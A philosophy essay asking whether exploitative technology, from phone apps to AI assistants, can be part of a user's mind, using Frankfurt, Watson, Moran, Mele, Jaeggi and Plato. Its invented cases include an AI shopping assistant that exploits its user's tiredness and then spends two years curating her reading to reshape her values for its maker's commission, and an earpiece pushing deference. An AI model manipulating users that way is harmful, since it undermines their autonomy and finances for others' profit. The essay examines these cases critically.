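Phones are much better candidates for being part of a person's mind than slot machines are. Clark is sure that his own phone qualifies. "Interference with my phone is like giving me some brain damage," he told WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds*. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks disagree. In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), they describe phones as "symbiotic partners" (a phrase highlighted in Downes 2025) that remain outside the mind and can become parasitic on the user.

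Brown and Brooks explain the comparison in a shorter essay in Open Forum, *The six-legged smart phone*. A parasite, such as a head louse, benefits from a close relationship that harms its host. In a mutualism both sides benefit, as when gut bacteria get food and improve their host's digestion and immunity. Brown and Brooks think that phones began as mutualists, helping users find their way and stay in touch. Some of the most popular apps then came to serve companies and advertisers better than users, who suffer lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders as a result.

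Similar shifts happen in nature. On the Great Barrier Reef, cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, but sometimes they cheat and bite the fish itself. The larger fish may then chase the wrasse away or stop visiting. To police such a partner, a host has to be able to detect the cheating and respond. Phone users have trouble with both, because companies don't advertise the methods they use to hold people's attention, and someone who needs a phone for banking and government services can't easily put it away. Brown and Brooks therefore prefer collective measures to willpower, and cite Australia's ban on social media for children as an example.

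Most of this would hold even if phones were parts of their users' minds. The reason for putting them outside is in the abstract of the journal article, parts of which readers quoted in a discussion on the news site frontpage. Brown and Brooks observe there that nobody designs notebooks, Scrabble racks or maps to exploit the people who use them. Smartphones do have such a design, and it isn't plausible, they think, that part of a cognitive system would be designed to thwart its user's goals in that way. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

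1. Companies design smartphones to further the companies' interests by thwarting the goals of users.
2. Nothing that someone designs to thwart a person's goals in this way is part of that person's cognitive system.
3. So smartphones are not part of their users' cognitive systems.

The opening premise is too broad. In a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that "more precisely" it is some of the apps that serve their makers. The argument then excludes only those apps, not the calendar or the contact list. The premise about cognitive systems is more important, because it is a version of the claim that a threat can't be part of what it threatens. In this version, the harm is also deliberate and benefits somebody else, which is not true of tumours or autoimmune disease. A fair test therefore needs an example of a part that exists because it serves something other than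 the whole.

### A gene that poisons its carrier's young

Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that spread through a population even though they don't help, and often harm, the organisms that carry them. Timms and Spurrett mention one in flour beetles called *Medea*. In effect, the gene makes both a poison and the antidote. A mother with one copy passes the poison to all her young, but only those that inherit the gene can make the antidote.

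Suppose she mates with a male who lacks the gene and lays a hundred eggs. About fifty of the young inherit *Medea* and survive, and the poison kills the rest. All her surviving young then carry the gene, instead of half of them. *Medea* spreads by killing the young that would compete with its carriers, even though the mother loses half her offspring.

Natural selection favoured *Medea* for what it does, which is the closest thing biology has to design. Yet *Medea* is part of the beetle's genome. It sits on one of her chromosomes, her cells copy it along with everything else, and her young inherit it in the ordinary way. A geneticist would be wrong to leave it off a map of the genome because it is bad for the beetle. So something can be part of a whole even if it exists because it serves interests opposed to those of the whole.

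Brown and Brooks could reply that a genome is all of an organism's DNA, including any that harms it, while a cognitive system has a function to perform for its owner. That distinction is reasonable, so *Medea* refutes only the general step from "serves another's interests" to "not a part". Fraud is a better counterexample for minds. A confidence trickster may spend weeks convincing a victim that a nonexistent investment is real. The trickster designed this belief to thwart the victim's goals for the trickster's benefit, but it is still the victim's own belief, because the victim acts on it by handing over the money.

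Timms and Spurrett report Ross's argument that nothing is wrong with the learning system in a gambling addict's brain. The cycle of action and feedback rewards this system, which can't settle on a model of real randomness because it didn't evolve to handle slot machines. The casino makes its money from that system, which is still part of the gambler. Spurrett adds that parts of a mind that learn from local rewards may pursue goals that conflict with the person's overall interests. A commenter on frontpage objected that most people's worst enemy is their own mind.

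If we accept all this about states in the head but hold things outside it to a stricter standard, we make location the deciding factor. We would then also have reason to doubt that even a harmless notebook could be part of someone's mind.

On a more modest reading, when Brown and Brooks say that phones are *better understood* as symbionts, they may mean only that comparing phones to parasites explains more than comparing them to notebooks. It does explain the conflict of interest better. But a symbiont can also be part of its host. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they still have some DNA of their own. "Symbiotic" describes how two sets of interests are related, and leaves open whether one thing is part of the other.

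### Origin, interests or function

Mitochondria also show that where something came from is a bad test of what it is part of, as does the trickster's lie, which came from outside too. If being made by a company ruled a device out, no implant could be part of anyone's mind, but even critics of the extended mind accept that one could.

Whose interests something serves doesn't determine whether it is part of a person's mind either. *Medea* is part of the beetle's genome even though it works against the beetle, and a good doctor isn't part of the patient they serve. By Timms and Spurrett's definitions, the same phone can also be benign when its owner looks up a train and hostile when the owner is deciding whether to go to bed. If membership followed interests, the phone would be part of the owner's mind for one purpose and outside it for another, perhaps within the same minute. Brown's question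 in a later feature from ANU, "who is benefitting here?", is a good one for users and regulators to ask, but they can't use the answer to determine where a mind ends.

That leaves function. The Prindle Institute (2022) compares a mind's parts to a car's motor, which is the car's motor because of what it does, wherever it is. But "function" can mean what a thing is *for* or what it *does*. If a part had to be for the good of the whole, *Medea* would fail, and the test would again depend on interests. For minds, the relevant function is carrying out some of the remembering, calculating or judging, which a component can do badly or for somebody else's profit.

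By this standard, a contact list that a phone's owner relies on does some of the owner's remembering, at least for those who accept the extended mind at all. A social media feed is harder to classify. Bruineberg and Fabry, in The Brains Blog's *Précis of Extended Mind-Wandering*, treat absent-minded scrolling as a form of mind-wandering that takes place partly in the phone, even though platforms seem designed to encourage it. A commentator in The Brains Blog's *Extended Mind-Wandering or Mind Invasion?* accepts that phone use can extend cognition but doubts that the user's own mind is wandering when advertisers, designers and other people have arranged so much of what comes next. The doubt is reasonable, but the fact that others profit doesn't justify it. A better reason is that a feed, like a television, mostly supplies things to think about and leaves the thinking to the viewer.

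The puzzle is hardest when the same operation both helps and exploits the user. A navigation app might always get its user home, but by a slightly longer route than necessary because a sponsor has paid for people to pass its shop. A single calculation does the user's route-finding and benefits the sponsor, so nobody could remove the hostile part and keep the helpful one.

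## The unwilling addict and the desires a person rejects

Unlike Cloud-Otto and the gambler at the slot machine, Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows what is working against him, and it is one of his own desires. Frankfurt described him in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own criticism of it.

The addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome the craving, but he always ends up taking the drug. He wants to take it, and he also wants not to. Frankfurt calls these first-order desires because they are desires to do something or refrain from doing it. The addict also has a second-order desire, which is a desire about his desires. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on.

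People can have desires about their desires without taking sides in this way. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and may even make sure he can't. The unwilling addict wants one particular desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks nobody counts as a person without such volitions. He contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton" addict, who may plan cleverly to get the drug but doesn't care which of his desires wins.

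Frankfurt uses "will" for whichever desire produces an action. The craving is therefore the unwilling addict's will, but it isn't the will he wants. He identifies with the wish to abstain, and distances himself from the craving, by forming a second-order volition. Frankfurt argues that the addict can therefore meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his own, and that he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt admits that this is puzzling, since the addict takes the drug because he wants it.

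### Two senses in which a desire is someone's own

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and externality* (1988, first published in 1976). He began with the difference between raising an arm to give a signal and having it rise in a muscular spasm. The spasm happens in the person's body, but the person doesn't do it. Frankfurt thought that something similar happens in minds. He granted that every passion must belong to somebody, but called this only a "gross literal truth" (quoted in Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions*, 2002). In a stricter sense, he thought, some of what goes on in people's minds is external to them, because they are as passive towards it as they are towards a spasm.

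A desire doesn't become external just by conflicting with another one. Frankfurt compares someone torn between a concert and a film with someone who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but notices in himself a spiteful desire to injure the man. If the concert is sold out, the first person will naturally go to the film. If the second person misses his chance to give the compliment, he won't settle for the injury as second best, because he doesn't rank the spiteful desire among his preferences at all, even at the bottom.

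Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives the starker example of a loving father who suddenly feels a desire to kill his son. The desire is real, but in Frankfurt's view it gives the father no reason to act, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

This distinction removes the contradiction in the puzzle, at least for desires that people reject. The addict's craving is part of him in the plain sense, because it occurs in his mind and nobody else's, and it threatens his health and his control over what he does. Someone who insists that such a threat can't be part of him can say that the craving isn't his in the strict sense. It can be his in the plain sense and not in the strict one, much as a spasm can be a movement of someone's body without being something that person does.

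The plain sense also covers desires with unusual causes. Scanlon says that if neuroscientists produced thoughts or desires in him by stimulating his brain, these would still be his in this sense, as his itches and pains are. Presumably the same is true of a desire that an AI system induces.

It is less clear why rejecting a desire should put it outside the person. Frankfurt describes rejection as a "psychic immune response" to unacceptable intruders. But an immune system can also attack the body's own cells, as it usefully does when it destroys a tumour, so an attack doesn't show that its target came from outside. Calling the craving external also can't explain why it is so hard to escape. The addict can't leave it behind as he could leave a bad neighbourhood, because it is his own desire in the ordinary sense.

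Scanlon raises a further doubt with the example of a husband who sincerely believes his wife's feelings matter, but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans. He knows this, so he always stops to consider her before he commits to anything. She would appreciate the effort, but she could reasonably wish he didn't need to make it. Scanlon thinks it would be odd to say that the husband's spontaneous reactions don't fully belong to him. If he is right, people can't disown a fault just by disapproving of it and keeping it under control.

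### Why a second-order desire should have authority

Frankfurt's theory depends on the second-order volition being the addict's own in a way that the craving isn't. But a volition is only another desire, and the addict could have desires about it too. Suppose he comes to find his wish to abstain self-righteous and wants to be rid of it. He would then need a still higher-order desire to take a side, and so on without end.

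Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He said that nothing stops the series except common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue", and that the tendency to keep forming higher-order desires leads towards the destruction of a person. He answered that a person can identify *decisively* with a first-order desire. That commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no question about them.

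Watson replied that this is either arbitrary or an admission that the orders of desire don't matter. If the person just refuses to form desires of a higher order, there is no special reason to think the desire she stops at represents her. If decisive commitment is what matters, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, without forming any desires about desires. Someone might also be a wanton about her own second-order volitions and not care which of them prevails. Watson argued that adding such volitions to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

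Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing any value in doing so. When people deliberate, they usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires should win, and their answers depend on ends and principles they would defend in a calm moment. For Watson, these ends and principles are the person's values, and they make up the standpoint from which she judges. She can reject one of them in light of the others, but she can't reject them all at once, because she would have nothing left to judge with.

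This account explains better than Frankfurt's first one why the craving seems alien to the addict. The craving leads him to act regardless of what he thinks is worth doing. The account also explains why his judgement has authority, because without that judgement there would be no standpoint for the craving to go against.

Frankfurt revised his account several times. In his lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) describes the version in which identification depends on a decision. Frankfurt compared it to checking a sum. A person could check the answer for ever, but at some point she stops because she expects further checks to give the same result, which is a better reason than fatigue. When two desires conflict, a decision in favour of one can make the other an "outlaw" that no longer has a claim on her. Holton objects that decisions don't guarantee an undivided mind, because a person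 might decide in favour of one desire over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

Frankfurt later put more weight on wholeheartedness, which means being undivided about what one wants. He held that people can't end their ambivalence just by deciding to. According to *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness about them or resistance to them. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of any inclination to change, rather than a further desire that needs approval.

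But someone can lack that inclination because she is exhausted, depressed or sedated. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, James Stacey Taylor argues that the analysis fails because it relies on a person's attitudes to her own desires. Rahel Jaeggi criticizes Frankfurt because she similarly doubts that identification can settle what is someone's own. Anything that can change a person's attitudes to her desires can also change which desires pass Frankfurt's test.

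### Moran on attitudes known only from evidence

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran approaches the problem through self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather rather than examine yourself for signs of the belief. By deciding whether it will rain, you settle what you believe. Moran thinks people normally know their own attitudes in this way, and that they are estranged from attitudes they can't know like this.

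He gives the example of a woman in psychoanalysis who learns that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. Her analyst has pointed out the signs, and they convince her. But when she asks herself whether her parent abandoned her, she concludes that the parent did not. She knows about her anger roughly as she might know about someone else's, and it doesn't change when she considers whether she has any reason to be angry.

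Moran's account has an advantage over Frankfurt's early theory because it distinguishes approving of an attitude for its usefulness from agreeing with it. The woman might come to welcome her anger, perhaps because it makes her a better novelist, and want it to guide what she writes. She would then have a second-order volition in its favour, but she would still be estranged from it because she would still think her parent had done nothing wrong.

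Moran's account works less well for cravings. The unwilling addict doesn't need evidence to know that he wants the drug, because he feels the craving. He can't deliberate the craving away, but the same is true of hunger, and few people feel estranged from their hunger. The account is most convincing for attitudes that ought to respond to reasons, such as beliefs, resentments and plans.

### An assistant that changes what its user endorses

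Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *AI as IA* that a company could program an AI advisor to steer users towards whatever profits the company or its partners, even when this conflicts with the users' values. An invented example shows how the theories of Frankfurt, Watson and Moran apply to such a system.

Ruth has an AI assistant that keeps her calendar, pays her bills and orders her groceries. Its maker earns a commission whenever she buys something it recommends. The assistant has detected that she spends most freely when she is tired, so it sends its recommendations at about eleven at night. She buys an espresso machine one week and a third winter coat the next, and regrets each purchase the morning after. She would rather save the money, and she wants to act on that desire.

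Ruth's position is a milder version of the addict's. The desire to buy is hers in the plain sense that she feels it and places the order. But she rejects it, so on Frankfurt's view it is external to her in the strict sense. Watson could say that she sees no value in a third coat. By Moran's standard, she is estranged from the desire to the extent that she learns of it from her bank statement and can't get rid of it by concluding that the coat isn't worth the money. All three can therefore say that the desire that threatens her isn't fully her own.

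Now suppose the company stops the late-night offers. Instead, for the next two years, the assistant chooses much of what Ruth reads, asks her what she enjoys most about the things she owns, and sometimes mentions that many people regret putting off their pleasures. Nothing it tells her is false. She gradually comes to believe that her thrift was mostly fear. She spends more than ever and is glad of it. When she considers whether a coat is worth the price, she concludes that it is. Her savings are running out, and the company still collects its commission.

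Experiments with writing assistants have found smaller influences that users didn't notice, but how often an assistant could cause so large a change is an empirical question. If it happened to Ruth, then under Frankfurt's theory the desire to buy would be her own in the strict sense. She wants to buy things, she wants to act on that desire, and she isn't restless about it. The threat to her savings is greater than before, because she has stopped resisting. So identification, which seemed the test most likely to keep threats out of the person, doesn't exclude this one.

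Watson's and Moran's theories have the same result. Ruth values the coat as well as wanting it, and her deliberation settles what she wants. Watson acknowledged the difficulty in his introduction to *Free Will*. He asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like the lives it gives them, might have second-order volitions and successfully act on them. In a footnote he added that the problem applies equally to his own theory.

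Frankfurt holds that people identify by default with most of what they find in their minds, usually without noticing, and that they may do so in weary resignation as well as with approval. This gives slow persuasion an advantage that the late-night offers lacked. If an assistant changes Ruth's desires slowly enough, it can avoid provoking her resistance and so never has to overcome it.

Frankfurt thinks that a person who does what she wants, from desires she wants to act on, has all the freedom anyone can conceive of. Oddly, by that standard Ruth's will is unfree when she buys the coat at eleven at night and regrets it, but free after two years of persuasion. The company that made her will unfree could apparently make it free by manipulating her more thoroughly.

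Frankfurt was willing to accept something close to this. His 1971 essay includes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would renew the craving if it began to fade. He has no more control over it than the unwilling addict. Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the two differ in whether what they do expresses who they are. Frankfurt suggested in a footnote that if somebody else had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them might be *fully* responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. So the company can't excuse itself by pointing out that Ruth is happy with her purchases.

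In his later lectures, Frankfurt says that what counts is people's present effort to define and manage themselves, not how they came to be as they are. This view is attractive when applied to someone who had a hard childhood and is trying to make something of herself, but less so when a company has shaped a person in order to determine how she defines and manages herself.

So far Ruth's assistant has only caused her desires, which doesn't make it part of her mind. Erler and Müller discuss that possibility separately, using the example of Theodore, who always has an AI moral advisor within reach and accepts its advice without hesitation. They say someone could argue from Clark's trust and glue conditions that when the advisor reasons about ethics, Theodore does too. They don't rely on this argument, because the extended mind thesis is controversial. But if the argument is sound, Ruth's assistant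 is more plausibly part of her mind after the two years than before them. One of the conditions is automatic endorsement, and Ruth had reason to distrust the assistant's recommendations while she regretted her purchases. The assistant meets that condition more fully as the company's control over her grows.

### Does it matter how she came to want it?

On historical accounts of autonomy, whether Ruth governs herself depends on how she acquired her attitudes as well as on what they are now. Alfred Mele argues for this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann is extremely hard-working because she values her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as gifted, but she also cares about other things and produces less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses her new life just as wholeheartedly.

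A theory based only on the present structure of their minds has to treat Ann and Beth alike. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this part of her life and Beth is not. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, without her having arranged it, and left her with values that she is practically unable to shed. For Mele, autonomy rules out only certain ways of acquiring values, so an autonomous person need not have created her own.

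John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to the process that produced it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it came about.

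Mele's account has clear implications for an implant that writes new values into someone's brain overnight, but its implications for Ruth are doubtful. The assistant worked through her capacities by giving her true information and plausible reasons, which she weighed. However, someone who chooses all the evidence can control the result without obviously bypassing anyone's judgement. It is also unclear whether she would be unable to give up her new values.

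Christman's original test does better, provided that paying attention includes knowing why the assistant recommends what it does. If Ruth had learned about the commission in the first month, she would probably have stopped listening. But the later question of how she would feel looking back is much less of an obstacle to the company. If Ruth saw a complete record of the two years, she might laugh and say she is grateful, because the assistant has shaped how she judges the desire as well as the desire itself.

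The Ruth of two years ago would have been appalled, but we shouldn't let her decide, because then people could never outgrow their earlier values autonomously. Someone raised in a strict sect might have avoided the friends who eventually led her out of it if she had known they would. The fact that she would once have been horrified by her later opinions doesn't show that they aren't her own.

Ordinary upbringing is a problem for both accounts. Suppose Ruth became thrifty because her parents praised her whenever she put her pocket money in a tin. At four, she could neither assess this influence nor refuse it. If shaping what someone endorses makes the result less her own, then Ruth's thrift was never fully hers, and the assistant only replaced one implanted value with another.

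Watson separates what people value from what their upbringing has accustomed them to. A woman may recoil from divorce even though she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Her aversion comes from her upbringing rather than her values. But this distinction helps only if her upbringing hasn't also shaped her judgement. If it had, she would think divorce wrong and be ready to defend her opinion.

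Mele can reply that parents don't bypass a small child's capacities for self-control, because she hardly has any yet, and that most people can later shed what they learned as children. This does distinguish Ruth's parents from Beth's brainwashers, but the difference matters less for someone who has had an assistant since early childhood, like the man in Clark's story whose software agent had run since he was five. The agent was part of his upbringing, and he had few established capacities for it to bypass.

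Another response is to ask what a person can still do with her values, however she got them. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes theories on which people are autonomous only if they can correct their values by an objective standard of what is reasonable. On such a theory, parents who teach a child to question what they tell her support autonomy better than an assistant that quietly withholds every argument for saving. But somebody has to decide which values are reasonable, and Ruth may disagree with the answer. Reath contrasts these theories with others that allow an autonomous person to have any values, as long as she accepts them on her own. This again raises the question of what counts as accepting something on one's own.

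Comparing motives is not enough, even though Ruth's parents wanted what was good for her and the company wanted a commission. Some parents teach their children to love the family business because they need someone to take it over. A daughter who runs the shop with pride for forty years does love it, whatever her parents' reasons were.

Even if Mele is right that Beth isn't autonomous, it doesn't follow that her new values aren't part of her. She deliberates with them, and they determine what she regards as a reason. If we said that they weren't hers, we would have to say whose standpoint she now judges from. Watson's point about rejecting all of one's values at once suggests that taking them away would not uncover the real Beth, because her old values are gone and without the new ones she would have no standpoint at all. It is better to say that the values are Beth's and that she lost control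 of her life when she acquired them. The values that defeat her self-government are therefore part of her. Ruth, by contrast, still wants to leave some money to her daughter, and if she ever checks how much remains, that wish could give her a reason to turn against the spending.

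## The feminist who giggles and alienation without a true self

H. is a deeply committed feminist who, to her own frustration, keeps slipping into behaviour she considers unemancipated. She giggles girlishly, feels an impulse to be "sweet and harmless", and experiences all this as not really her. The case comes from Rahel Jaeggi's *Entfremdung* (2016), which first appeared in 2005 and is known in English as *Alienation*. Haverkamp (2016) recounts it in *Reconstructing alienation*, a review of the book.

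The giggle threatens H.'s self-government in a small way, because she keeps doing something her own judgement rejects. It may also threaten her interests, if people take her less seriously. Unlike the addict's craving, it won't ruin her health.

### Whose giggle is it?

One answer is that the conviction is H.'s own and the giggle is left over from her upbringing. Frankfurt would say something similar, since H. doesn't identify with the giggle. But a sceptic could say that the giggle shows the real H. because it comes without effort, while she picked up the feminism later. Both answers assume that there is a real H. inside, and that either the giggle or the feminism hides her.

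Jaeggi rejects this picture, which she calls the container model of the self. As Haverkamp explains, we could identify a person's true will only by separating it from the desires that her surroundings have manipulated, but surroundings influence how every will forms. H. learned to giggle from other people, but she presumably learned her feminism from other people too.

Jaeggi has another reason for avoiding the idea of a true self. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse described people so absorbed in an alienated life that they no longer notice anything wrong. If a critic can always reply that contented people have lost touch with their real selves, nothing those people say can count against the critic's theory.

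Frankfurt's later work seems to avoid the problem by holding that what a person cannot help caring about shapes her will, so we need not look for a hidden essence. According to Haverkamp, Jaeggi objects that this presupposes a coherent underlying will that ranks a person's volitions, when people's volitions are often incoherent and ambivalent. H. may be unable to help caring both about equality and about whether people find her pleasant. Being unable to help something is also poor evidence that it is one's own in any special sense, since by that standard H.'s giggle would be more her own than her conviction.

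Jaeggi also does not divide H. into several selves, one for each pattern of behaviour. One person has to have all these experiences. If one self held the convictions and another did the giggling, it would be hard to explain why H. is embarrassed.

Her own view is that the conviction and the giggle both belong to H., and that the problem is how H. relates to the giggle. H. doesn't "participate" in it, although she is the one giggling.

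### A relation of relationlessness

Jaeggi defines alienation as a "relation of relationlessness", by which she means a deficient relation and not the absence of one. A woman can become estranged from her husband, but not from a man she has never had anything to do with. A doctor who can't stop thinking about the fee schedule is alienated from the medicine he practises. On this view, being "mine yet alien" is the ordinary condition of anything a person is alienated from.

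Jaeggi's solution is simpler than Frankfurt's. He needed two senses of "hers", so that the addict's craving could be hers in one sense but not the other. Jaeggi needs only one sense and an account of how well or badly a person relates to what is hers. H.'s giggle can therefore be hers and still be a problem for her.

The definition requires only a loose relation between a person and what she is alienated from. People can be alienated from a job or a government, and neither is a constitutive part of anyone's mind. So if someone feels alienated from an AI system, it follows only that the system is somehow bound up with her life, not that it does some of her thinking. But on Jaeggi's account, we also can't infer that a component is outside the person because it feels foreign or because she can't accept what it does.

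### Making something one's own

For Jaeggi, the opposite of alienation is appropriation, the activity of making something one's own. It always involves integrating what one finds and transforming it, and it never reaches a final state in which a person is completely at one with herself. Alienation sets in when this activity stops. The newspaper Ny Tid explains appropriation by contrasting knowledge someone has merely memorised with knowledge she can work with. A student who has memorised a rule of French grammar makes it her own once she can use it to say what she wants.

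Karl Marx also used the idea of appropriation. In his early writings, workers put their powers into what they make, and they are alienated when they can't get those powers back by recognising themselves in the product. Jaeggi objects that this reduces appropriation to recovering something that was already one's own. Neuhouser, in his review of *Entfremdung*, points out that for Jaeggi, what is appropriated may be truly foreign at first. A component that a company designed could therefore become a person's own, just as a language that other people invented can.

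Jaeggi's standards for success emerge from her cases. One concerns a young mathematician who used to live in the city, eat fast food and devote himself to his work. He and his girlfriend marry for tax reasons, she becomes pregnant, and they move to the suburbs. He has chosen every step, yet he feels as if an alien power were running his life. According to Haverkamp, Jaeggi thinks he has lost sight of practical questions, such as what to do and what kind of person to be. To appropriate his life, he would have to see that it could go differently.

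Another case is an ambitious junior editor who dresses a little too well, imitates his boss's gestures and has an opinion on everything. His difficulty is that he hasn't found his own way of filling his role. Jaeggi doesn't object to social roles themselves, which she thinks people need. To succeed, H. has to recognise her inner conflict and respond to it. More generally, people should be able to fit their changes and mixed feelings into a story that makes sense to them, without having to get rid of the mixed feelings.

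H. could meet these standards in more than one way. She might realise that she giggles whenever she has contradicted a man, decide that she no longer needs to soften her disagreement, and gradually stop. Or she might conclude that her idea of an emancipated woman was too solemn, and keep giggling with a clear conscience. In both cases she would have understood the giggle and done something about it. A theory of the true self would have to specify in advance which outcome was right.

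### An earpiece that H. cannot change

Suppose H. also has trouble recognising faces and reading expressions, and has worn an AI earpiece for years. It tells her who is speaking and how they seem to feel, and it suggests replies, which she repeats as automatically as other people return a smile. The manufacturer trained it on ratings from the people its users talk to, and those people preferred agreeable women, so it has her apologise for interrupting and laugh at jokes that aren't funny. H. has noticed this and hates it, but she can't find out why the earpiece suggests a particular line, there is no setting to change, and she can't follow a group conversation without it.

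She meets some of Jaeggi's standards, since she knows there is a conflict and can describe it. But she can hardly treat each reply as an open question while five people are talking, and nothing she does affects what the earpiece suggests next time. She can slowly change her giggle, though, by practising pausing or asking a friend to nudge her, even though she can't inspect the workings of her brain that produce it and it therefore has little of what Clowes calls reflective transparency. The process of making the earpiece her own has stalled, so if it is part of her mind, she is alienated from part of her mind.

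People can sometimes appropriate a component they can't alter. Ny Tid notes that appropriation doesn't require total control, and people come to terms with a stammer or a bad temper they can't get rid of. H. might learn to treat a suggested apology as a sign that she has just said something forceful, and carry on. This would change the earpiece's role in her life, even though its software stayed the same.

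But this works only if the earpiece stays the same. If it learned from her refusals and rephrased its suggestions until she went along with them, it would undo each adjustment soon after she made it, which a stammer doesn't do. Components that adapt in someone else's interest are therefore harder to appropriate than components that can't change.

### Has an ideal self come back?

Jaeggi says she judges only the form of a person's relation to herself, not its content. Mertel, in *Self-appropriation vs. self-constitution*, doubts that she has left the old picture behind. Jaeggi describes successful appropriation as "having oneself at one's command", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat. He wanted a standard of psychological health that doesn't depend on what people want, and proposed that a healthy person can will things and endorse her own willing. Mertel thinks this splits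 the self into two tiers, one in charge of the other, and revives an ideal of self-mastery immune to outside forces. Sørensen (2019), in *Alienation Reconsidered*, similarly complains that Jaeggi equates the good life with autonomy, though he would like her to be less wary of claims about human nature.

They are right that Jaeggi has an ideal, but it concerns how people deal with themselves and doesn't require a true self waiting to be found. Similarly, a dentist can tell that a jaw works badly without having a view on what the patient should eat. Mertel's complaint about outside forces seems overstated, since someone who appropriates a thing also lets it change her. Jaeggi does have to accept that her ideal is not neutral. She measures people against standards they already hold, and as Haverkamp notes, this kind of criticism applies only to the extent that people value autonomy. It has little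 to offer someone who sincerely thinks it best to be led.

A more damaging criticism is that Jaeggi leaves it entirely to the individual to overcome alienation. Haverkamp finds that in Jaeggi's cases the cure always seems to be a change in the sufferer's thoughts and attitudes. Haverkamp's review ends by advising readers who fail to get themselves at their own command to "visit a shrink". Amini, another reviewer, finds the theory's social and historical content extremely thin.

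Mertel adds that there are things a person should not appropriate. His example comes from the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who described a child crying out in fear at seeing him, a black man. Fanon had to respond somehow to the image of him that the child had learned, but making it his own would have meant taking part in his own subjugation. The society is at fault for such a failure to appropriate.

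The same could be true of H.'s earpiece. If she refuses to feel at home with a voice that makes her grovel, she may be showing good judgement, and advice to work on her attitude would mainly benefit the manufacturer. Jaeggi can agree. She says in her introduction that her approach opens the way to criticising the institutions people live in, though Neuhouser observes that she doesn't develop this idea.

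### When an exploitative component fits well

Ruth, whose shopping assistant spent two years persuading her that her thrift was only fear, is a harder case. She spends wholeheartedly and can explain coherently how she changed. If only the form of her relation to herself matters, she seems not to be alienated, even though the company still earns a commission from her spending. Jaeggi can't reply that the real Ruth is thrifty, because Jaeggi doesn't believe people have a true self of that kind.

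The best reply starts from Jaeggi's introduction, where she writes that alienation concerns what stops people from living well, and above all what stops them from properly asking how they want to live. A person can be content with her answer even though somebody else narrowed the question. If the assistant left every good argument for saving out of Ruth's reading, it hid alternatives from her, much as the mathematician lost sight of his. Neuhouser makes the general point that what matters is how the self determines what it is, not what it takes itself to be. A critic can therefore object to how Ruth came to her view without knowing how much she ought to save.

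The drawback of this reply is that it counts Ruth as alienated even though she doesn't feel estranged from anything. Neuhouser notes that Jaeggi pays little attention to Marx's idea that some practices alienate people however they feel about them, and the reply needs a similar idea. Forst goes further in *Noumenal Alienation*. He understands alienation as the loss or denial of autonomy and doesn't rely on any particular notion of authenticity, so Ruth's feeling that her new desires are truly hers wouldn't settle whether she is alienated.

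Evidence could prove this critic wrong, which distinguishes the diagnosis from Marcuse's, even though neither treats contentment as decisive. The critic would have to withdraw the diagnosis if the records showed that the assistant had fairly presented the case for saving, that Ruth could have changed what it recommended, and that it had responded when she objected.

An assistant could pass even this test and still exploit Ruth. It might tell her about the commission, give her both sides and follow every setting, and she might cheerfully overpay each month because she likes how it helps her choose. On Jaeggi's view, she would have made the assistant her own and would not be alienated from it. That seems right, because losing money through something is different from being estranged from it. If the assistant were also part of her mind, it would still threaten her savings.

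## The divided city and Korsgaard's account of self-constitution

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the phrase "master of himself" is absurd, because the same person would be both master and subject. He makes sense of it by dividing the soul into a better part and a larger, worse part. A man is master of himself when the better part controls the worse, and people reproach him when the worse part gets control.

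Socrates' argument for the division starts from thirst. A thirsty man may refuse to drink because he thinks the drink will harm him. The same thing can't both want and refuse the drink at once, so Socrates concludes that appetite urges the man to drink and reason holds him back. He adds a third part, spirit, which shows itself in anger. A man called Leontius wanted to look at some corpses and was so disgusted with himself that he cursed his own eyes. Since spirit can be angry with appetite, the two must be different.

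These parts correspond to three classes in Socrates's ideal city. The rulers decide what is good for the whole city, the soldiers carry out their decisions, and the farmers, craftsmen and traders supply what everyone needs. The city is just when each class does its own work. A carpenter and a cobbler could swap tools with little harm, but a trader who uses his wealth to push his way into the army, or a soldier who makes himself a ruler, ruins the city. Plato describes injustice in a person in the same way, as a civil war in which one part of the soul revolts against the whole and claims power that doesn't belong to it.

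### Combat and constitution

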